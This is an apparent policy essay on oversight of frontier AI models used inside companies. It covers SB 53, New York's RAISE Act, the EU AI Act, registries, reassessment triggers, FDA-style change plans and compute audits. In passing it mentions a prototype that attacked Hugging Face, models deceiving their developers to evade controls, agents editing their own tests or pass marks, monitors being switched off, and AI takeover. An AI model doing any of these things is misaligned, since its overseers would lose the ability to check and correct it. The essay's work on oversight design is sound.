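Supporters of use-based regulation want to regulate what people do with AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. They worry that licences and technical standards for models would burden research, and would rather let developers experiment freely. The EU's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, largely took this approach (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

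Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can be much more burdensome because they apply to many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The same might have applied to a manager who used a chatbot to draft the job description. Some companies would probably have given up on using AI.

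This is a convincing argument against HB 1709, but not against every use-based rule, since a legislature could write one that covered only final decisions on loans. The better objection is that use-based rules come too late for dangers that arise during development. If a model learns to deceive its developer during training, the bank that later buys access to it can't detect or correct the deception.

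In principle, a use-based law could treat AI research itself as a risky use. It would then need to exclude thousands of students and small laboratories, which would mean distinguishing developers by size.

### Rules that depend on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to the companies that develop the most powerful models. They compare these companies to banks, which provide services continuously. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so American law regulates many financial services through the firms that offer them, with requirements that often depend on a firm's size. Regulating the product itself makes more sense for drugs, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does afterwards.

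Frontier developers are similar, because their models constantly face new attacks and a fault in one system can spread to others. For example, a model with the wrong goals might help build its successor or monitor the company's security.

Many of the dangers do not come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to train its own systems. An employee might sabotage the company's safety controls, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, one a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other much weaker but trained on such information. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Hundreds of small models working together raise a similar problem, since each could be far below a compute threshold.

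Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is an illustration, and they suggest that a law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. They expect a company-based trigger to need fewer updates because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also spare startups and let officials concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

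A trigger based on the company suits process regulation better than either of the other triggers. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype, whatever its training compute, because OpenAI built it. It would also have covered the company's test environments and its handling of the warnings in May.

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that a company knows early whether a training run will cross the threshold. A company also knows early how much it plans to spend, but it may be unclear which spending counts. The sample law depends partly on whether the company has the "express or foreseeable aim" of building a model that reasons about as well as a typical person, and an auditor could dispute that for months. A test based on compute spending would be easier to apply because companies have invoices for chips and cloud services, though someone would still have to separate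 spending on research from spending on serving customers.

A company might also try to evade the rules by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, such as banking, where they check whether firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be especially obvious in AI, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

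The more serious problem is that a small team may one day reach a dangerous capability cheaply, perhaps by using methods that the leaders discovered. A billion-dollar threshold would not cover that team. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the largest developers would need supervision even then, and they are surely right, since those companies would probably encounter new dangers first. But company-based rules can only delay the spread of capabilities that already exist.

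### The mixed triggers in force

SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Those that meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report and report critical safety incidents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

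New York adopted the same combination. Its original law used compute to decide which developers were large, but an amendment replaced compute with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to risk. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and have only the basic duties. If it kept the model for its own research, it would not have to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as large developers must. A test based on spending would count this company as a large developer.

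SB 53 also has a gap at the companies it does cover, because its main safety duties apply only to their frontier models. A model like o1-mini falls outside those duties even if a large developer makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid that would avoid this, in which a company with one model above the threshold must follow the rules in all its risky activities. California could adopt it without changing the threshold.

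The EU uses both training compute and official judgment. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it can't use its safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype that a company never plans to release may therefore fall outside the Act, however much compute was used to train it.

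California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on spending on compute would meet all three criteria reasonably well if an auditor confirmed the figure. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need new legislation.

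### Registration

Regulators also need to find out which companies have met the trigger. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5 percent. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and developers will share the cost of running it.

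The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as large. Most companies will probably register anyway, because being caught operating illegally would hurt them more than the fine.

In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a more ambitious registry that would cover models as well as companies. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Hadfield argues that officials cannot write good rules without this kind of information, and that running a registry would help them build expertise.

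Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. This would press foreign developers to register, since they would lose customers if they didn't. The government could also stop sales of a model quickly by suspending its registration.

Both registries would give officials too little information about internal models. New York's form identifies the company but doesn't list its models, and Hadfield's proposal applies to developers that want to deploy a model in the country. OpenAI could have complied with either without mentioning the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. A more useful registry would require covered companies to list every model they use for substantial internal work, including those they never intend to sell.

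## Which changes should require a new assessment

A list of a company's internal models, and the risk assessments behind it, would go out of date within weeks because staff keep retraining the models, connecting new tools and widening permissions. Regulators can keep assessments current in two basic ways. A fixed-interval rule requires the company to repeat an assessment on a schedule, such as every three months, even if nothing has changed. A change-based rule requires the company to repeat it after a material change, meaning one large enough to alter the risk.

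A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because officials can see when a report is late, but a model can change a great deal between two dates. A change-based rule requires assessments when they are most needed, but someone has to decide which changes are material, and at present that is nearly always the company.

### What the laws require for a model that is never released

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its most detailed duty at release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.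 Because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, a model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report.

Large developers have two other duties that do cover internal models. First, they must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Second, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Read literally, the second duty requires companies to pass on the assessments they have made, but not to make a new one each quarter.

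Each company decides what counts as a substantial modification and explains its method in the framework. The law doesn't define a "material modification" of the framework itself either (DLA Piper, 2025), although a company must publish and justify such a modification within 30 days.

The company's criteria for modified models also apply only to the transparency reports that come with deployment. If a developer greatly extended the abilities of an unreleased model in April and openly called this a substantial modification, it would not have to tell the state until its next summary, which might be due in June.

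SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. The attorney general can enforce a promise to reassess after any 5 percent rise in a test score, so a company risks much less by promising to reassess after "significant" changes. The maximum penalty is also modest, since late amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis.

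#### New York

The RAISE Act has nearly the same text. This year's amendment added its quarterly summaries. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes them as matching California's, but the rules for changing the reporting schedule differ. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services, while a company in California only has to inform the state in writing. New York also requires companies to describe their methods "in detail". A company that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

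Neither state requires a new assessment after any particular change to an internal model.

#### The European Union

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that changes in training compute, inference compute or "affordances" can trigger evaluations. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as run code or reach the internet.

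Signatories also write a Model Report and must update it when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include new tools and more inference compute. For their most capable models on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months. These triggers are better than the American ones because they cover changes made without retraining, though the company still judges whether a change is material.

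It is unclear how much of this applies to a model that never goes on sale, because the Model Report is due when a developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that most internally deployed models would count as being on the market. They cite a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, under which a model counts once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. But the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

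A developer could claim this exemption for its research agents. The Commission could answer that an agent writing the training code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. That seems the better argument, but no court has decided the question. If the developer won, officials would have to rely mainly on its general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

### The gaps since January 2026

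Kwon and Casper compared these rules and a US Senate bill as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can't be sure whether the term depends on hours of use, the number of staff involved or how much the company relies on the results. A model may also go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it.

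Compliance is checked at particular moments, but internal models change continuously. Customers want a stable version of a product, whereas staff can train an internal model every day, connect it to other models or split it into variants for different jobs. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though no single change looked important.

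Regulators also know far less than the companies. When a product is on sale, users complain about it and researchers test it, but regulators get no such evidence about an internal model. The Senate bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. In California and New York, companies send summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking them against the underlying results.

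None of these gaps has closed. The final RAISE Act still does not define "extensively". The January analysis already covered the Act's register, which lists developers but not their models.

Lawmakers have done the most to address the lack of information. In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require developers to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In New York, a bill from May would add outside verification of compliance with the RAISE Act. It was still in committee in July, according to a copy on the bill-tracking site Smith Moses (2026).

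California may soon go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the legislature adopted them, independent testers could check a model before its developer decided to release it. They might not check it again after every important change, depending on how the rules were worded.

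The recommendations would also expand incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to judge their own changes, because an incident is often the first sign that a company has misjudged one.

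Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, are more favorable to SB 53. They describe a bargain in which companies with the technical knowledge design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. This produces information for later laws without making today's practices permanent. Several choices remain open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

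The writers know the subject from several perspectives. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. Their defense of flexibility is reasonable for a first law, but the bargain was flexibility in exchange for verification, and a year after SB 53 passed, most of the verification is still only planned.

### What a useful report would contain

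A regulator can't tell whether a model has changed much unless successive reports answer the same questions. Charnock and colleagues propose a set covering four subjects: what internal models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. They would give priority to these questions:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one?
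- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of models available to the public?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question would be especially informative if companies answered it every quarter. A fall from 90 percent to 30 percent would show that AI systems had taken over work that people used to check, even if every test score stayed the same.

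Charnock and colleagues want companies to file a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They suggest treating a change as significant when it invalidates a company's published argument that its internal use of AI is safe. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its last report. It would still have to report new kinds of sensitive work, even if it believed the old argument covered them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly.

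Companies also have legitimate secrets. Disclosing that an internal model belongs to a new family could reveal a pretraining run long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company draws up its first inventory of internal models.

Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. They reason that published frameworks create a written record that officials can use if a company's claims turn out to be false. But officials can use that record only if somebody discovers the falsehood, and outsiders may never learn what an unreleased model could do. Charnock and colleagues recognize that reports are hard to verify, and they call for more outside access.

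### Twenty small updates

Suppose a company reassesses a model only after a material update, which it defines as one that raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than 5 percent. It makes one update a week for 20 weeks, and each raises the score by 2 percent. The gains compound to about 49 percent (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), but the company never reassesses the model because no single update exceeds the 5 percent threshold.

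The simplest remedy is a cumulative limit, which compares each new version with the last one the company fully assessed. With a 5 percent limit, the third update would require an assessment, because three 2 percent increases compound to about 6.1 percent. The table compares this with other rules, assuming the company finishes any required assessment before it uses the new version.

| Rule | Full assessments in 20 weeks | Largest rise without one |
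|---|---|---|
| More than 5 percent in a single update | 0 | 49 percent |
| More than 5 percent since the last full assessment | 6 | 4 percent |
| More than 20 percent since the last full assessment | 2 | 20 percent |
| Every 13 weeks, whatever has changed | 1 | 29 percent |

The nuclear rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, has the same weakness as the first row.

Six full assessments in 20 weeks may be too many. If each took a month, the company couldn't keep up, and it might save its improvements for a few large updates that are harder to understand. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring quick automatic tests on every update and a full assessment only at the cumulative limit. The tests must compare each update with the last assessed version, because a test accurate only to within 3 percent can't reliably detect a gain of 2 percent from one update but can easily detect an accumulated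 gain of 20 percent.

#### What a score leaves out

A small rise in a score can also bring a large rise in danger. An attack on a computer network might take 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 12 percent of attempts (0.90²⁰), if the steps are independent. An update that raises its reliability to 94 percent per step is a relative improvement of only 4.4 percent, below the company's threshold, but the model now succeeds in 29 percent of attempts (0.94²⁰).

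Some changes do not affect the score, such as letting a model start training runs or switching off the program that monitors it. MCAS on the 737 MAX similarly became much more dangerous when Boeing extended what the system could do. No single percentage can capture changes like these, so a regulator needs its own definition of a material change that includes events that always count as one.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does. The test could be whether the company relies on the system for important work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closer to the danger than any label such as "research", but officials would mostly have to trust the company's description. A limit on total inference compute would be easier to check and harder to evade, though it could cover a harmless model that staff use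 heavily and miss a dangerous one they use rarely.

For internal models, changes that require a new assessment might include any new tool or permission that lets a model act outside its test environment, any new role in training or monitoring other models, any weakening of safeguards, and any cumulative rise above a stated limit. A full assessment should still happen every few months, because every other trigger depends on somebody noticing and reporting a change.

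A public definition would also remove the disadvantage of being precise, since all companies would have to follow the same rule. But officials might choose a bad definition or fail to update it. New York can respond faster than California because its act provides for rulemaking, which the new office might use to define these terms. California would probably need another law.

### Approving changes in advance

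Medical regulators had a similar problem with software that learns. A manufacturer in the United States normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a hospital's software improved every month as it learned from new patients' data, the manufacturer might spend more time applying for reviews than improving the software.

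In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assessment must cover the combined effect of the changes as well as the effect of each one, so before the first update, the FDA considers whether small changes could add up to a large one.

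Suppose a program reads heart monitors and warns nurses when an adult patient is about to get worse. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on new hospital data to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer's protocol states where the data will come from, how engineers will retrain the program and which separate patient records they will test it on. Every new version must detect at least 95 percent of real emergencies and perform no worse than the old version for any group of patients. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will install the update, tell hospitals about it and watch for problems.

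A version that detects 96 percent of emergencies with fewer false alarms can go to hospitals without a new review. If a version detects only 93 percent, the manufacturer has to keep the old one. A version for children or one that recommends drug doses falls outside the plan, however well it performs, because it changes what the device is for. Lowering the 95 percent standard also generally requires a new review, because it changes the plan.

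### Could a frontier developer plan its changes?

A plan could clearly work for some updates, such as changes to a filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. The plan could set a minimum rate for stopping known attacks and a maximum rate for blocking harmless requests. The company could then improve its filters within days, without officials having to approve each version. Similar plans might work for monitoring tools, or for smaller versions of a model that score lower than the original on every test of dangerous abilities.

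New training is much harder to plan. The medical plan mainly protects patients from a program that gets worse, but a frontier model can become more dangerous by becoming more capable. The protocol would need to set limits on some abilities as well as minimum standards for safeguards, and companies don't have reliable tests for every ability that matters. They also can't list abilities that nobody expects. Probably nobody could have described the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack in a plan the year before. The plan would have to treat any unexpected behavior as outside its terms and require staff to stop using the model until they had reassessed it.

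A medical device also has a stated purpose, which makes it fairly clear when a change requires a new assessment. A general-purpose model sold to millions of people has no such boundary. Setting one is easier inside a company, because managers decide which jobs the model does and which systems it can reach. A plan could cover a coding agent that works on one set of files, has no internet access, and has its changes reviewed by a person. Letting the same agent edit its successor's training data would then require a new assessment, even if its weights had not changed.

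The company would also have to prevent AI agents from editing the test, the pass mark or the records that the regulator will see, because otherwise a good result would mean very little. Unlike a heart-monitoring program, an AI model can help write its own next version, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. People outside the team making the update should hold the test and set the pass mark, and replace the test when models begin to score close to the maximum.

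Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment test before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely, so a check before internal use is practical. A plan would let the company skip this check for routine changes if it told the regulator beforehand which changes it considered routine. Regulators could first allow plans to cover changes to filters and monitoring tools, for which developers can already state a pass mark, and require a new assessment for new training until developers have shown that they can predict its results.

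## Counting and limiting the compute used for AI research

Records of compute use depend less on a company's judgment than its reports of material changes do. Every training run, failed experiment and AI research agent uses time on chips, and the software that assigns jobs to those chips can log each one. An auditor with access to the logs can follow research as it happens, even if the company never releases the results.

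*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, adds a practical reason. Only a few companies have enough chips for frontier work, and outsiders could check, now or in the near future, how much compute is in use and how companies divide it.

Some figures on compute use are already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track. In the week of 13 to 20 July, 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). But this figure covers only one week, excludes the compute used to serve customers, and comes from Anthropic itself. In a compute audit, an outsider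 would check such figures regularly.

### From a log entry to a published figure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how regular audits could work. Dean and Larsen write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier developers to start "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

Each company would begin by logging all the work its chips do. An entry for a research job would give the hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible, and the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would link to that agent and to any jobs or agents that the job started in turn. An auditor could then trace a night of automated experiments back to whoever started them. When customers or staff use a model, the entry would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of it is later used for training.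 It would include the conversation unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

Chips differ in speed, so the company would convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. One research job in the sample log uses 96,000 chip-hours on newer GB200s. If a GB200 did the work of 2.5 H100s, that job would count as 240,000 H100-hours. The company would publish its conversion rates because they affect every total.

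AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the entries by whether the work makes models more capable. Chips that are switched off or waiting as spares would count as idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
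| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66 percent appears to include 2 percentage points of customer use that the company later trains on. Most of the compute taken from research goes to customers, so the company keeps earning money from its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and running its products in 2025, so the invented company starts out more focused on research than OpenAI was that year.

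The company would publish these percentages perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also briefly describe about 30 projects that it had not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that group belonged under capabilities research, the chance of the sample including at least one misclassified project would be about 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰). A sample of this size is therefore likely to reveal large errors, provided that readers can recognize a misclassified project from a short description.

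Dean and Larsen want companies to face penalties for false figures. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or a separate law. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more carefully if they could be liable for them.

An independent auditor would verify each disclosure. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see did what the company claims and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs both checks, including restrictions that do not mention compute. For example, to confirm that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait before a new model does capabilities research, an outsider would need to know what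 all of the company's chips were running on those days.

Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of their system too unreliable to verify a slowdown if a company wants to mislead the auditor, but they estimate that added measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a reported share of 20 percent could really be 26 percent, which is nearly a third more research than a 20 percent limit allows. An audit that accurate could easily confirm a cut from 66 percent to 20 percent, but it could not enforce a limit of 5 percent, which is smaller than the error itself.

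### What counts as capabilities research

The audit depends on sorting the work correctly, which is difficult because safety, product and research teams share models and staff. Anthropic's agents were doing safety research when they studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but better supervision could also help a company train stronger models. An engineer who reduces the compute a model needs to run helps customers, and also lets the company run more research agents on the same chips.

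Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as AI research, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. They admit they have no precise definition.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The limit should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their activities to avoid it. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. The simplest definition that passes all three tests is everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and customers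 can still get access to models and learn what the models can do.

The proposal would count some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up progress. It would not be concerned with small jobs such as Anthropic's supervision experiment, which was so cheap that it would hardly matter whether it was counted. The proposal would exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, but it suggests dropping either exception if it proves too hard to judge.

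Counting too much is sensible for a rule meant to slow research, but it may hurt safety teams. If their work counts as capabilities research, they will have to compete with the company's main training runs for a share of the same 20 percent, and they will probably lose.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid much of the sorting. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. The auditor would then mainly check that the company had published the research, and wouldn't have to decide what it was for. A company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

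The proposal acknowledges that publication could make safety research less useful, because companies would avoid using their real production code in work that rivals can read. It would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent and let researchers ask auditors for exceptions. Publication also has a drawback for a policy of slowing down, because it makes any advance from the safety work available to developers everywhere.

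### Limits on share, on total and on single runs

Once auditors can measure research compute, a government can limit it. According to Wiblin, California officials have proposed giving the state this power. The limit could apply to the share of a company's compute used for research, the total amount of research compute, or the size of a single training run.

A cap on share lets a company use up to a fixed fraction of its total compute for research. If total compute doubles, a 20 percent cap allows twice as much compute for research. Frontier developers' total compute has been much more than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

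The table follows a company that starts with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, quadruples its compute every year, and would use 66 percent of it for capabilities research if it could.

| Chips used for capabilities research | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 660,000 | 2.64 million | 10.56 million |
| Cap of 20 percent of all compute | 200,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
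| Fixed cap of 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under the 20 percent cap, the company's research falls at first but passes its old level after about ten months, because 4ᵗ reaches 3.3 (the ratio of 66 to 20) when *t* is about 0.86 years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. If the company's compute grew at that rate, the return would take 13 months. Even after that, the company does only 30 percent of the research it would have done without the cap.

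A cap on the share of compute used for research also allows a large company more research than a small one, and lets any company raise its research limit by serving more customers. This may make the cap easier for the industry to accept.

A fixed cap stops the growth but is harder to set. Officials would have to choose one number for companies of very different sizes or negotiate one with each. They would also need to revise the caps as methods improve. If researchers learned to get the same results from half the compute, 200,000 chips would do the work that 400,000 did before. A regulator could raise a fixed cap gradually as a company showed that it could control its agents, much as the FAA raised Boeing's production limit.

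Ending a cap can be dangerous, especially a fixed one. If the company in the table returned to using 66 percent of its compute for research, its research compute would jump by a factor of 3.3 after a cap on share, and by a factor of more than 50 after a fixed cap that had lasted two years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this danger in an international agreement that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 while the agreement restricted its use. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion then would be about 25 times faster than without the extra compute. These factors are guesses, because nobody has seen an intelligence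 explosion, but a government that imposes a fixed cap should plan to loosen it in stages.

A cap on the compute used in a single training run would be closest to existing law, but it would limit the size of each run rather than the pace of research. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running at half its peak speed can do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks. A company with that cluster could therefore finish two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every four weeks without exceeding a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run.

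A company's researchers and agents could also keep improving their methods while they waited for permission to do a larger run. Lifland warns that these unused improvements would build up and cause a sudden jump in capability once officials approved the run, and that China might steal them in the meantime. This is a strong reason to limit total research compute, particularly now that AI agents do so much of the work.

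In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

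The Institute for Progress (IFP) would instead hold a limit in reserve, applying it only to the riskiest kinds of automated research, and only after they crossed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources to serving customers or to research that makes automation safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, also writing for IFP, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly implemented regulation could do. They still want the government to see more of what happens in automated research, and compute audits would help with that even without a cap.

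### Checking the chips themselves

Researchers were working on ways to verify training well before anyone proposed these audits. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for checking whether large training runs comply with rules (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep its data, code and checkpoints, and inspectors would rerun short pieces of training to see whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could build up a large hidden supply.

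Shavit's design suits a rule about what a company trained and how large the run was, but it is less suited to a limit on all research, which includes thousands of small experiments and the agents that run them.

More recent work tries to verify what a whole data center is doing. One goal is to prove that a group of chips only runs finished models and does no training, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Large training runs spread a model across many machines that constantly exchange data, while answering customers' requests usually needs much less traffic between machines. A network tap, which records that traffic, can help tell the two apart. Attestation uses protected hardware to sign a statement of which software ran. A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its code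 or data, but proving a full frontier training run this way is still a research problem.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government penalties, should be enough to enforce rules within one country. It wants stronger hardware checks for international agreements because a state has more ways to interfere with equipment than a company does. This seems right, and it means a government could start compute audits without waiting for new chips. The hardest question is whether training was for safety, and better hardware would not settle it. A network tap can show that training took place, but a person still has to judge its purpose.

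### Secrets, better algorithms and developers outside the rules

Companies have good reasons to keep detailed compute logs private, because the logs show when a large training run began, how big it is and which experiments came before it. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on its research speed for similar reasons. Publishing only percentages would protect most of this information, though descriptions of sampled projects could still reveal some of it. The AI Futures Project points out that companies could use AI systems as auditors and erase their memories afterwards. But such an auditor might well run on a model built by one of the audited companies, so a regulator would need to test it independently.

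If the companies agreed on limits among themselves, they could also break American competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count under the Sherman Act as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A limit set by law would avoid most of this problem.

Some critics doubt that compute is still worth counting. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that pretraining compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to. This matters less for a company-wide audit than for thresholds on individual models, because the audit also counts the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and later training.

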